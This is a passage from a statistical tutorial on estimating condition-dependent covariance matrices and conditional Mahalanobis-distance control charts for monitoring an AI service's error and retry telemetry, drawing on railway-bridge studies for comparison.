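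Bursts can make one hour of traffic strain a service much more than another hour with the same number of requests. Xiang and colleagues measured burstiness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by their mean. The ratio is 1 for requests that arrive independently at a steady rate and higher for bursty traffic. Alibaba's largest general-purpose model had bursty traffic on Monday and Tuesday and steady traffic on Thursday and Friday, while a role-playing model had no bursts during the day they studied. The researchers suspect that the difference comes partly from programs that submit requests in batches. Using burstiness itself as an operating condition would be risky, because programs that resend failed requests also cause bursts.

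For these sources the operator has no formula and must estimate the effect from reference data. The part that follows from counting need not be estimated again. If C(n) is the matrix of counting variances at n requests, the covariance matrix after correction for the mix is

Σ(z, n) = C(n) + R(z),

where R(z) contains everything else. Suppose the error rate has a standard deviation of 0.75 points in hours with 400 requests. Counting accounts for 0.7 of that, and since variances add, the rest has a standard deviation of √(0.75² − 0.7²) = 0.27 points. An estimator that ignored n could mistake the noise of quiet hours for an effect of night or weekend. The split works only if the extra variation doesn't shrink with traffic; where requests fail in groups, C(n) needs a multiplier as well.

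### Why bridges are harder to explain

Bridge engineers can seldom calculate these changes in covariance in advance, because they often don't know what causes them. Gonzales, Ülker-Kaustell and Karoumi (2013), in *Seasonal effects on the stiffness properties of a ballasted railway bridge*, studied a bridge whose tracks lie on crushed stone (ballast). Its natural frequencies were up to 35% higher in winter than in summer, and their variance also increased considerably. The frequencies rose in a step, and only after several days below 0 °C. Gonzales and colleagues suggested that frost had stiffened some of the materials. *Temperature dependence of ballast stiffness on a railway bridge* (2013) says the reason for such a step is unknown, but suggests that frozen water binds the stones together.

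If that theory is right, part of the extra variance could come from an unrecorded condition, as it does when the user mix is unrecorded. Because the ballast takes days to freeze, a reading taken at −2 °C may come from a frozen or an unfrozen bridge. Mixing the two states would increase the variance of every frequency that frost raises and make those frequencies appear to move together. That would fit the high correlations on the KW51 bridge in cold weather, but this explanation is only a conjecture, and the measuring equipment could also be the cause. On a bridge in Munich, Neumann and colleagues found that one of their temperature-corrected scores had two peaks, possibly because of a second, unmeasured condition.

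An AI operator who suspects that a change in user mix has altered the correlations can often check with existing logs, by splitting the requests by client and recalculating the correlations within each group. A bridge engineer who suspects frozen ballast would need new sensors to check.

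## Estimating a covariance matrix that depends on conditions

Estimating Σ(z) from reference data is difficult because a covariance has to be computed from many hours of data, and no two hours have exactly the same traffic and user mix. Any estimate must therefore combine hours with different conditions. The methods differ mainly in which hours they combine and how much weight they give each one.

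### Covariance as a regression problem

The covariance of metrics j and k under conditions z is the average of a product:

σⱼₖ(z) = E[(xⱼ − mⱼ(z))(xₖ − mₖ(z)) | z].

Regression estimates exactly this kind of quantity, an average that depends on z. The work has three steps:

1. Fit m(z) and subtract it, as in mean-only correction. This leaves the remainders rᵢ = xᵢ − m(zᵢ) for each hour i.
2. Within each hour, multiply the remainders in pairs, including each one by itself.
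3. Smooth each product over z. The smoothed squares are the variances and the other smoothed products are the covariances.

Errors in the fitted mean carry through to the covariance estimate. Suppose that in busy hours the fitted mean is 0.2 points too low for the error rate and 0.3 points too low for the retry rate. The product of the two residuals in those hours is then too high by 0.06 on average, which looks like covariance. A fitted mean that follows the data too closely absorbs ordinary variation and makes the variances too small.

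Dividing each metric's remainders by their overall standard deviation before multiplying them, as Neumann and colleagues do, keeps a response time in milliseconds from dominating an error rate in percentage points in several of the calculations below. Operators of services with little traffic can also subtract each hour's known counting variance from the squared remainders and add it back after smoothing.

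### The kernel estimator

The simplest way to smooth the products is to take a weighted average in which hours with similar conditions count most. Neumann and colleagues did this in their first paper on conditional covariances, using the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1964:

Σ̂(z) = [K_h(‖z₁ − z‖) r₁r₁ᵀ + … + K_h(‖zₙ − z‖) rₙrₙᵀ] / [K_h(‖z₁ − z‖) + … + K_h(‖zₙ − z‖)]

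Here z stands for the conditions of interest and zᵢ for the conditions in hour i. The matrix rᵢrᵢᵀ contains all the pairwise products of the entries of rᵢ. The distance ‖zᵢ − z‖ measures how much the conditions in hour i differed from z, and the kernel K_h turns that distance into a weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the result a weighted average.

The usual Gaussian kernel gives an hour at distance u a weight proportional to exp(−u²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Compared with an hour with identical conditions, an hour at distance h gets 61% of the weight, one at 2h gets 14%, and one at 3h gets about 1%.

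The table shows four hours of invented data for estimating the covariance of the error rate and the retry rate at 5,000 users, with a bandwidth of 1,000 users.

| Users | Error-rate remainder | Retry-rate remainder | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

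The weighted average is 0.12. With a bandwidth of 3,000 users, the busiest hour would get a weight of 0.61 and the estimate would rise to 0.25. The unweighted average of the four products is 0.31.

The kernel's shape matters much less than its width. According to *Generalized nonparametric temporal modeling of recurrent events*, the Gaussian kernel is about 95% as efficient as the best shape, and even a flat window reaches about 93%. When there are several conditions, the operator should put them on a common scale before calculating distances, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation, because a difference of 1,000 users is not comparable with a difference of one percentage point in the share of batch jobs.

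The estimator is weakest at the edges of the data. Every other hour is quieter than the busiest hour on record, so the average for that hour leans toward quieter conditions. *A Functional Perspective on the Conditional Covariance Comparison Problem in Dementia Analysis* uses the same covariance estimator but estimates the mean with a local straight line, which is less biased near the edges. The operator could smooth the products in the same way, but a local line can give some hours negative weights, so the result may not be a valid covariance matrix.

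### Choosing the bandwidth

A large bandwidth averages over many hours, which reduces noise but also smooths out real changes. In the extreme case, every hour gets the same weight, and the estimate is the single constant matrix used in mean-only correction. A small bandwidth can follow rapid changes, but each estimate uses data from few hours and is noisy.

The best bandwidth depends on how the covariance changes with conditions and on the amount of data. Neumann and colleagues simulated three sensors whose correlations depended on temperature in different ways. For a constant correlation, the best bandwidth was very large. For a correlation that dropped sharply around 0 °C, it was about 2 °C with ten readings at each temperature step, and between 1 and 1.5 °C with a hundred.

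Cross-validation chooses the bandwidth from the data. The operator fits the model to part of the reference period with several candidate bandwidths, uses each to predict the held-out hours, and keeps the one with the smallest error. Since nobody can observe the true covariance of a single hour, the comparison has to use that hour's products. Neumann and colleagues describe two criteria, both added up over the held-out hours:

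- the squared differences between the entries of rᵢrᵢᵀ and those of Σ̂(zᵢ);
- the squared Mahalanobis distance rᵢᵀΣ̂(zᵢ)⁻¹rᵢ.

They use the geometric mean, √(h₁h₂), of the best bandwidths under the two criteria. The distance alone would be a poor criterion, because overestimating every variance makes the distance smaller.

A single product of two metrics is very noisy, so cross-validation can select a poor bandwidth. If two standardised metrics are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, their product averages 0.5 but has a standard deviation of about 1.1. On a road bridge near Hamburg, Neumann and colleagues found that the bandwidths from cross-validation clearly smoothed too much, and they reduced them by hand. An operator should therefore plot the estimated variances and correlations before accepting a bandwidth. Each pair of metrics can also have its own bandwidth. On the KW51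 railway bridge, with temperature as the only condition, the best bandwidths ranged from about 0.5 to 1.9 °C, but the exact choice made little difference.

Hours close together in time resemble one another, so the operator should hold out whole days or weeks rather than single hours. Suppose 2 pm on a Tuesday is in the validation set while 1 pm and 3 pm are in the training set. All three hours have a similar number of users, and if retries were unusually high that afternoon, they were probably high in all three. A tiny bandwidth then predicts the held-out hour well by nearly copying the hours on either side, although it would do badly on any other Tuesday. *Fast covariance estimation for sparse functional data* likewise notes that leaving out all of one subject's observations protects better against overfitting than leaving out single observations.

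The held-out weeks should also cover the same conditions as the rest. Neumann and colleagues recommend grouping the stretches of data by their average conditions and holding out the same proportion of each group. They advise against just taking the last few weeks. For an AI service, this could mean holding out one in five weeks from each of the busy, ordinary and quiet groups.

Other researchers do hold out later data. *Nonparametric Inference of Conditional Expectile Functions in Large-Scale Time Series Data* describes fitting a model to the earlier part of a series and scoring its forecasts of the rest. Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues (2022) used a similar scheme, with monthly steps, for electricity data from Great Britain in *Additive Covariance Matrix Models*. Testing on later data is closer to how a live monitor works, but it needs a long record. With one year of data, the model would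 have to predict December without data from an earlier December.

### Several conditions at once

Kernel estimates need many hours of data close to the conditions of interest, and such hours become rare as the number of conditions grows, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Suppose each condition is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and an hour counts as close if it is within 0.1 of the value of interest on every condition. In a year of 8,760 hours, about 1,750 are close with one condition, 350 with two, 70 with three and 14 with four.

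**Random forests** choose the groups of similar hours from the data. Alakuş, Larocque and Labbe (2022), in *Covariance regression with random forests*, build many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the hours in two at some value of one condition, such as 8,000 users. At each step the algorithm tries splits on a random selection of the conditions and keeps the one with the largest value of

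√(n_L n_R) · d(Σ_L, Σ_R),

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of hours on the left and right of the split, and Σ_L and Σ_R are their covariance matrices. The distance d is the square root of the summed squared differences between the matrices' entries, counting each covariance once. The factor in front discourages splits that separate a handful of odd hours. For 1,000 hours it is 500 for an even split and 140 for a split into 980 and 20, so the uneven split wins only if its matrices differ more than 3.6 times as much.

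Each tree uses a random 63% of the hours. To estimate Σ(z), the algorithm finds the final group that z falls into in each tree and collects the hours in that group that the tree did not use for its splits. It then calculates one ordinary covariance matrix from all the collected hours. A condition that doesn't affect the covariance rarely produces a good split, so it has little influence on which hours the forest combines. A drawback is that the estimate changes in steps as z varies.

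Alakuş and colleagues also provide a test of whether a condition affects the covariance. They fit forests with and without the condition and measure how much the estimated matrices differ. They then repeat the comparison hundreds of times, each time shuffling the conditions among the observations. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, they conclude that the condition affects the covariance. In data on four thyroid-related measurements from 3,275 people, diagnosis and sex had a clear effect on the covariance matrix, but age did not (p = 0.42), although other studies had found that average hormone levels change with age. A condition can therefore affect the mean m(z) without affecting the covariance Σ(z). With hourly telemetry, the operator should shuffle whole weeks, because shuffling single hours would destroy the correlation over time and make chance differences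 look significant.

**Additive models** give each condition its own smooth curve and add the curves together. With the number of users z₁ and the share of batch jobs z₂, each variance or covariance becomes

σⱼₖ(z) = a + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

A penalty on curvature keeps the curves from fitting noise. Because every hour of data helps to estimate both curves, the model can make predictions for combinations of conditions that rarely occur. It does so by assuming that a given rise in batch jobs adds the same amount to the covariance however many users there are. If batch jobs raise the covariance only when the servers are already busy, the estimate will be too high in quiet hours and too low in busy ones.

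An additive model with interactions replaces the separate curves with a joint surface f(z₁, z₂), so the effect of batch jobs can depend on the number of users. Fitting it also requires data for combinations of conditions, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly as conditions are added.

**Neural networks** can also predict the products from the conditions. Neumann and colleagues trained small networks with one or two hidden layers to minimise squared error. A network can represent interactions that nobody specified in advance, but the operator must choose its size and training settings, and its estimates are hard to explain.

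### Invalid covariance matrices

Some of these methods can produce a matrix that cannot be a covariance matrix. Suppose three metrics, A, B and C, are standardised to have a variance of 1, and the fitted correlations are 0.9 for A and B, 0.9 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. Each correlation is possible by itself, but the three cannot occur together, because the first two require B and C to have a correlation of at least 0.62.

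The monitor would still calculate squared Mahalanobis distances from this matrix. Suppose that in one hour A is 1.6 standard deviations below its mean, while B and C are each one standard deviation above theirs. This hour is highly abnormal, because B and C normally rise and fall with A. But its squared distance is about −35, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

A valid covariance matrix gives every weighted sum of the metrics a variance of at least zero. The kernel estimate is always valid if all its entries use the same bandwidth, because it is then an average, with positive weights, of the matrices rᵢrᵢᵀ, each of which is valid. Using separate bandwidths for each pair of metrics can make the estimate invalid. The forest gives a valid matrix because it calculates an ordinary covariance matrix from one set of hours. Additive models and neural networks, as Neumann and colleagues use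 them, fit the entries as separate regression targets, so the resulting matrix may be invalid.

Neumann and colleagues repair an invalid matrix by shrinking it towards a multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Σ̄(z) = (1 − ρ) Σ̂(z) + ρ v I.

Here v is the average of the p variances on the diagonal, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 (not a correlation). In the example, any ρ above 0.12 makes the matrix valid. With ρ = 0.2, the correlations become 0.72, 0.72 and 0.24, and the abnormal hour's squared distance becomes 48, far above the 1% limit of 11.3 for three metrics. A much smaller ρ is usually enough.

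Shrinkage also pulls the variances towards their average, so it is safe only on standardised metrics. Suppose the error rate has a variance of 0.04 and the response time, in milliseconds, has a variance of 10,000. With ρ = 0.01, the error rate's variance would rise to about 50 and its standard deviation from 0.2 points to 7. The monitor could then hardly detect any change in the error rate.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Dynamic Covariance Models with Random Forests*, leave the covariances unchanged and add the same amount to every variance, just enough to make the matrix valid. That is too little for a monitor, because if one combination of metrics ends up with a variance of 0.001, a harmless change in that combination will produce a very large distance. With either repair, the operator should require every combination of metrics to have a variance well above zero.

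Gioia and colleagues avoid the problem by using the modified Cholesky decomposition. They put the metrics in order and model each one as a regression on those before it. Additive models then predict the regression coefficients and the logarithms of the residual variances, and any values of these quantities give a valid covariance matrix. The drawback is that the coefficients depend on the order of the metrics. They ordered their 14 electricity regions from north to south, and an AI operator might follow the path of a request, from time to first token to errors to retries.

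### What the simulations found

In a simulation the true covariance is known, so researchers can measure each method's error. Neumann and colleagues simulated two metrics whose means, variances and covariance depended smoothly on two temperatures with daily and yearly cycles. They applied all five methods to each of 50 simulated datasets. The two additive models had the lowest error in the estimated covariance, followed by the neural network and the kernel estimator. The forest had a clearly higher error than the rest.

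In a companion study, Neumann and colleagues tested how the number of conditions affects each estimator's error. They again simulated 50 datasets, each with 8,760 hourly readings of two metrics, and gave the kernel estimator and the forest two, three or four conditions. The kernel's error rose with each added condition while the forest's stayed almost constant, but the kernel was still more accurate even with four conditions.

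The extra conditions in that study represented faulty sensors and had no effect on the metrics. The results therefore show how well each method handles irrelevant conditions, not how well it estimates the effects of four conditions that do affect them. The researchers also point out that the smooth true covariance put the forest at a disadvantage, because a forest can only approximate a smooth surface with steps.

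The forest does better than a linear covariance model when the true covariance changes in steps. In one simulation by Alakuş and colleagues, a decision tree with eight final groups determined the correlations of five variables, and the forest was clearly more accurate at every sample size from 50 to 1,000. When the data came from the linear model, that model became more accurate than the forest as the sample grew. An AI service may have both gradual and sudden effects, since the user mix tends to change gradually while a queue can build up suddenly once servers are full. The forest was also among the better methods on the KW51 bridge.

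Yu and colleagues tested a related forest with 10 or 20 conditions, of which only one or two mattered. They had only 100 observations of at least 100 variables, so they also set small covariances to zero. Their kernel estimator could use only one condition at a time. With 100 variables and 10 conditions, of which one mattered, the kernel's typical error was 5.2 when it used that condition, compared with 6.4 for the forest and 7.2 for a constant matrix. When the kernel used an irrelevant condition, its error was 7.1, hardly better than the constant matrix, so choosing the right condition mattered more than choosing the better method. When two conditions mattered, the forest's error was 8.4, compared with 8.6 for a kernel that used one of them, but this difference was small given how much the results varied between datasets.

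None of these experiments used data from an AI service, and both studies by Neumann and colleagues estimated the covariance of only two metrics. The experiments are a reasonable guide to which method to try first, but the operator should choose by comparing the methods on held-out weeks of its own data.

### How uncertain the estimates are

An estimated correlation of 0.8 in busy hours may rest on thousands of hours or on a dozen. Bootstrapping measures the difference by re-estimating the function from resampled data. Ordinary bootstrapping draws single observations at random, which would break up the correlation over time, so *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies* describes block bootstrapping:

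1. Divide the reference data into blocks, such as days or weeks.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new dataset is as long as the original.
3. Estimate the covariance function from the new dataset at a fine grid of conditions.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the standard deviation of the estimates at each grid point.
5. For a 95% interval, go 1.96 of these standard deviations to either side of the original estimate.

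A variant uses overlapping blocks, which start at every possible hour. The paper tested both methods on 10,000 simulated datasets, with 100 resamples each and two shapes for the true covariance function. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true covariance 89% to 92% of the time on average. The ordinary blocks did slightly better than the overlapping ones.

Despite that average, coverage was far too low below 0 °C, where data were sparse, and close to 100% above 0 °C. The estimates near −5 °C were strongly biased towards zero because the true covariance was largest there and the kernel averaged it with smaller values from warmer readings. Resampling cannot reveal this bias, because every resampled dataset has the same shortage of cold readings and goes through the same smoothing.

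For an AI service, data are likely to be sparse during record traffic, public holidays and unusual mixes of users, and intervals can be too narrow in those hours. The operator should therefore also record the effective number of hours behind each estimate, which for kernel weights wᵢ is (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²). This number is 2.8 in the four-hour example above. Weekly blocks suit a service with a weekly cycle, but a year has only 52 of them.

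### How much data an AI service needs

A monitor with p metrics must estimate p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances. With 20 metrics, it must estimate 210 functions of z and 20 conditional means from the 8,760 hours in a year.

Too little data makes healthy hours look abnormal. If n independent, normally distributed hours are available for estimating one covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new healthy hour averages not p but about

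p(n − 1)/(n − p − 2).

A December with nine weekend days has 54 weekend hours between midnight and 6 am. With 20 metrics, a covariance matrix estimated from those hours alone gives an average distance of 33 instead of 20, not far below the 1% limit of 37.6. With 20 hours or fewer, the matrix has no inverse.

Estimating covariances from telemetry takes more hours of data than the formula suggests, because neighbouring hours partly repeat the same information. If the correlation between remainders is 0.75 from one hour to the next and fades steadily over longer gaps, a year of data provides about as much information on covariances as 2,450 independent hours. The table applies this to a target of at most 10% inflation in the average distance.

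| Metrics | Functions to estimate | Independent hours per matrix | Actual hours per matrix | Matrices a year can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 67 | 240 | 36 |
| 8 | 36 | 100 | 360 | 24 |
| 20 | 210 | 232 | 830 | 10 |

The last column is a best case because it assumes the hours are spread evenly over the conditions. Even then, three conditions at three levels each make 27 combinations, which is too many for eight metrics. Smooth methods and additive models can work with less data, because smooth methods do not estimate a separate matrix for every combination and additive models share data among combinations. But the table shows why most operators should begin with five to eight metrics, and perhaps run separate monitors for speed and answer quality.

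More frequent measurements help only a little. Five-minute data have twelve times as many rows as hourly data, but each row is computed from fewer requests and resembles its neighbours even more. However often it is sampled, a year of data contains each season only once, so if correlations rose in December, the operator cannot tell whether the cause was the season, a large new customer or a model release in late November. With a year of data or less, it is safer to leave season out of Σ(z) and rely on measured traffic and user mix.

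In the electricity study, Gioia and colleagues had about 80,000 half-hourly records from five years. Their covariance matrix had 105 parameters, and they considered more than 900 possible effects on these parameters. After cross-checking on a separate year of data, they kept only 80 effects and left many parameters constant. The most common effect was the time of day, which influenced the leftover variance in every region. An AI operator with one year of hourly data has about a ninth as many records and should expect to keep fewer effects.

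### Which estimator to try first

It makes sense to start with the simplest model and add flexibility only when it improves predictions for held-out weeks. A suitable score for each held-out hour is

log det Σ̂(z) + rᵀΣ̂(z)⁻¹r,

where lower is better. The determinant, det, grows with the variances, so the first term penalises a matrix that allows for too much variation, while the second penalises one that allows for too little. Apart from constants, this is the likelihood that Gioia and colleagues used to choose their 80 effects.

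1. **A constant matrix after mean correction.** It has the fewest numbers to estimate. If the shuffling test finds no effect of the conditions on the covariance, the operator can stop here.
2. **A kernel estimate with one condition,** probably the number of users. It has a single bandwidth, always gives a valid matrix and is easy to plot. Trying each candidate condition in turn also shows which one matters most.
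3. **An additive model with two to four conditions.** Additive models were the most accurate in the five-method simulation and do not need data for every combination. The operator has to check for invalid matrices and repair them.
4. **A random forest,** if the plots show sudden changes or there are many candidate conditions. It is also a useful check on the additive model, because it makes no assumption that effects add up.
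5. **Interactions,** one pair at a time, and only where the reference period covers the combinations well.
6. **A neural network.** It was less accurate than the additive models in the simulation and requires the most choices, so it is worth trying only with several years of data or many similar services to learn from.

The operator should keep a few weeks out of this whole comparison. The model that scores best on the validation weeks probably does so partly by luck, so the operator can estimate its error fairly only on weeks that weren't used to choose it.

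## From the fitted model to an alarm

The fitted model gives a conditional mean m(z) and a conditional covariance matrix Σ(z) for each hour. The monitor still has to reduce that hour's metrics to a single number and check whether it is high enough to call an engineer.

### The conditional Mahalanobis distance

Neumann and colleagues put the conditional mean and covariance into the squared Mahalanobis distance and called the result the conditional Mahalanobis distance:

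d²(z) = (x − m(z))ᵀ Σ(z)⁻¹ (x − m(z))

Here x is the list of metrics for the hour. The expected values, standard deviations and correlations now all depend on the conditions.

Take an invented service with two metrics and one operating condition, day or night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-error rate: mean | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Tool-error rate: standard deviation | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
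| Retry rate: mean | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Retry rate: standard deviation | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Correlation | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If day and night count equally, the pooled matrix that mean-only correction uses for all hours is the average of the day and night matrices, with variances of 0.20 and 0.625 and a covariance of 0.10. For remainders u and v, variances a and b, and covariance c, the squared distance is

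d² = (bu² − 2cuv + av²) / (ab − c²).

One night, the tool-error rate is 4.4% and the retry rate 6.5%, so the remainders are 1.4 and 0.5:

- pooled matrix: (0.625 × 1.96 − 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.115 = 9.9
- night matrix: (1.00 × 1.96 − 0.24 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.25) / 0.3456 = 5.4

For two metrics, 1% of healthy readings cross a limit of 9.21. Using the pooled matrix therefore causes a false alarm, while the hour is fairly ordinary under the night matrix.

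The next day, the rates are 2.4% and 4.5% in one hour, so the remainders are 0.4 and −0.5:

- pooled matrix: (0.625 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.115 = 1.7
- day matrix: (0.25 × 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.25) / 0.0036 = 22.8

With the pooled matrix, this hour looks more normal than the average healthy hour, whose squared distance is 2. But during the day, retries usually rise with tool errors, because programs and users resend what failed. Here errors rose and retries fell, as they would if a bug stopped the app from resending failed requests. If the metrics are normally distributed, a healthy daytime hour reaches a squared distance of 22.8 about once in 88,000 hours.

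Under the same assumption, the healthy service's distance computed with the pooled matrix exceeds the limit of 9.21 in about 7% of night hours and almost never during the day. The conditional distance exceeds it in 1% of hours, day or night.

### Conditional scores

A distance of 22.8 tells the engineer that something is wrong, but not what. Principal component analysis can help. It finds the combinations of metrics that vary most, then those that vary less, so that no two combinations are correlated. Conditional principal component analysis does this separately for each set of operating conditions, by splitting the conditional covariance matrix into

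Σ(z) = A(z) Λ(z) A(z)ᵀ.

The columns of A(z) are the combinations, or directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ(z) contains the variance along each one. The conditional scores are the remainders measured along these directions, each divided by its standard deviation:

s = Λ(z)^(−1/2) A(z)ᵀ (x − m(z))

In a healthy service, the scores are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one under every condition. One chart can therefore cover day and night. Their squares also add up to the squared distance. The directions are perpendicular and have length one, so Σ(z)⁻¹ = A(z) Λ(z)⁻¹ A(z)ᵀ, and

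sᵀs = (x − m(z))ᵀ A(z) Λ(z)⁻¹ A(z)ᵀ (x − m(z)) = d²(z).

For the day matrix, the two directions are:

- 0.32 × tool errors + 0.95 × retries, with a variance of 0.277;
- 0.95 × tool errors − 0.32 × retries, with a variance of 0.013.

The faulty hour has scores of −0.66 and 4.73, and their squares add up to 0.43 + 22.35 = 22.78. Nearly all of the distance comes from the combination of more errors and fewer retries, which has a standard deviation of only 0.11 points on a healthy day.

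Other ways of standardising the metrics give the same total. For example, an operator can put the metrics in order and compare each one with the value predicted from the earlier ones. The tool-error rate is 0.4 points high, or 2 standard deviations. During the day, the expected retry rate at that error rate is 5.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The actual rate of 4.5% is 4.33 standard deviations too low, and 2² + 4.33² is again 22.8. The individual deviations depend on the order of the metrics, but this version is easier to explain to the engineer on call.

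It also avoids the problem that the signs of principal components are arbitrary. Software may return the second component as more errors with fewer retries at 2 pm and as the opposite at 3 pm, so the same fault scores 4.7 and then −4.7. The squared distance doesn't change, but the scores would cancel out in a chart that averages them over time. The order of the components can also change when their variances cross. An operator who averages principal component scores needs to keep the signs and order consistent across conditions.

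### Putting the scores back on the original scale

Engineers find percentages easier to read than scores. Neumann converts the scores back into adjusted readings:

x̃ = x̄ + A Λ^(1/2) s

Here x̄ is the overall mean of the metrics, and A and Λ come from the pooled covariance matrix of the remainders. The adjusted reading is as unusual for an average hour as the real reading is for its own conditions.

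| | Tool-error rate | Retry rate | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 2.5% | 5.5% | |
| Night hour, as measured | 4.4% | 6.5% | 5.4 |
| Night hour, adjusted | 3.5% | 5.9% | 5.4 |
| Day hour, as measured | 2.4% | 4.5% | 22.8 |
| Day hour, adjusted | 4.3% | 4.5% | 22.8 |

If the formula used m(z), A(z) and Λ(z) again, it would return the original readings, with the effect of the conditions still in them. The covariance matrix of the uncorrected metrics would also be the wrong choice, because it includes the swing between day and night. According to Neumann, using that matrix gives the first component too much weight and makes the adjusted readings vary too much.

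The operator can pass the adjusted metrics to any existing dashboard or anomaly detector, as Neumann and colleagues point out. But the operator needs to label them clearly as adjusted, because the service never had a tool-error rate of 4.3% and nobody should report that figure to a customer.

### Limits for single readings

The simplest control chart plots d² hour by hour and raises an alarm whenever d² exceeds a control limit. If the metrics are normally distributed and the model is correct, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are metrics. The limit of 9.21 comes from this distribution.

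A 1% limit is too low for most hourly monitors. Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm, which should be long in a healthy system and short in a faulty one. If healthy readings are independent and each has probability α of crossing the limit, the average run length is 1/α. At 1%, an hourly monitor gives a false alarm about every four days. An operator who would accept a false alarm every 30 days, or 720 hours, needs a limit of 13.2. An operator who runs a separate monitor for each of many customer groups needs a higher limit still. Even with an average run length of 720 hours, about a tenth of healthy runs end within 76 hours, so an early false alarm doesn't prove that the limit is wrong.

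Real metrics are rarely exactly normally distributed, and no fitted model is exactly right. Neumann and colleagues therefore set the limit from the distances in the reference period. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they use the 99.9th percentile of those distances. For six sensors on the road bridge near Hamburg, this gave limits of 32.8 with one covariance model and 49.7 with another, where the chi-squared distribution would have given 22.5.

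The operator should calculate this quantile on healthy weeks that were not used to fit the model, because a model fits its own data better than new data and the limit would otherwise be too low. Extreme quantiles also depend on very few readings. In a year of 8,760 hourly readings, only the nine highest distances determine the 99.9% limit, and all nine could come from the same day.

An empirical limit doesn't fix mean-only correction. In the day-and-night example, the operator could lower the overall false-alarm rate to 1% by raising the limit for the pooled matrix to about 13.7. But all the false alarms would still come at night, in 2% of night hours, and the daytime fault, at 1.7, would be even further below the limit.

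### Why hourly readings are not independent

A queue that builds up at 2 pm is often still there at 3 pm, and a large batch job can run all afternoon. Conditional scores correct only for measured conditions, so much of this persistence remains in them.

On a chart of single readings, persistence mainly makes false alarms cluster. If readings cross the limit in 1% of healthy hours, but always in runs of five, a new run starts only about once every 500 hours. Neumann and colleagues therefore count the readings above the limit instead of treating each one as a separate alarm.

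For a given false alarm rate, the average run length is shortest when false alarms are evenly spaced. If one came exactly every 100 hours, an operator who started the monitor at a random moment would wait 50.5 hours on average. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that if each healthy reading has at most a probability α of causing an alarm, the average run length is at least (1 + 1/α)/2, however the readings depend on one another. To guarantee an average of 720 hours, the operator needs an α of 1 in 1,439, which raises the limit for two normally distributed metrics only from 13.2 to 14.5. The guarantee holds only if α is correct for each hour, so it doesn't protect against a badly fitted model.

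### Small faults that persist

Suppose a bug adds 0.12 points to the daytime tool-error rate and leaves retries unchanged. This raises the average squared distance from 2 to 3. On the chart of single readings, the distance then exceeds the 1% limit in about 4% of daytime hours, so the first alarm takes about 25 daytime hours on average if the readings are independent.

The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) chart finds such faults sooner by accumulating evidence. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, introduced it as the multivariate version of an older chart for one metric. Applied to conditional scores, it keeps a running average ω and calculates a statistic T²:

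ωᵢ = κsᵢ + (1 − κ)ωᵢ₋₁, starting from ω₀ = 0

Tᵢ² = ((2 − κ)/κ) ωᵢᵀωᵢ

The smoothing parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0.2, the last three hours have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, starting with the latest. At κ = 1, the chart uses only the latest hour and T² equals d². The factor (2 − κ)/κ compensates for the smaller variance of an average, so T² for two metrics still averages about 2 in a healthy service with independent scores.

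Random variation partly cancels out in the running average, but a persistent shift does not. At κ = 0.2, the small bug raises the mean T² by 7.2 after ten daytime hours and would raise it by 9 in the long run, compared with 1 on the chart of single readings.

A difference of 0.12 points is harder to detect at night, when it is small compared with the normal variation and adds only 0.04 to the squared distance. Over a 12-hour night, the running average loses 93% of the evidence it collected during the day, so the chart starts almost afresh each morning. With κ = 0.05 it would lose only 46%, but it would react more slowly to new faults.

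Commonly used values of the smoothing parameter are higher than 0.05. *Monitoring Confounder-adjusted Principal Component Scores with an Application to Load Test Data* (Neumann, 2025) gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as choices for small shifts. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses the chart for one metric to detect concept drift, a change in the relationship between a machine learning model's inputs and the correct answers. It gives 0.15 to 0.25 as the usual range for the parameter and 200 to 370 readings as a common target for the average run length.

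The running average can also delay the detection of a large fault. Suppose one score's average has drifted by chance to −0.8 when a fault pushes the score itself to +4. At κ = 0.2, the new average is 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 4 = 0.16, so the score's contribution to T² falls from 5.8 to 0.2. On the chart of single readings, the same score contributes 16. Because of this inertia, Lowry and colleagues advise always running a chart of single readings alongside the MEWMA chart.

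The operator can apply the chart to the scores or to the adjusted metrics. Both give the same results if the chart for the adjusted metrics measures deviations from x̄ and uses the pooled covariance matrix, because the conversion between scores and adjusted metrics is then the same every hour. After a false alarm, Neumann resets the running average to its starting value, because old evidence could otherwise set off the alarm again.

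### Setting the limit by resampling

Dependence between hours does more harm to a MEWMA chart than to a chart of single readings, because the variation in neighbouring hours no longer cancels out. If each score has a correlation of φ from one hour to the next, fading steadily over longer gaps, the variance of the running average is larger than the formula assumes by a factor of

(1 + φ(1 − κ)) / (1 − φ(1 − κ)).

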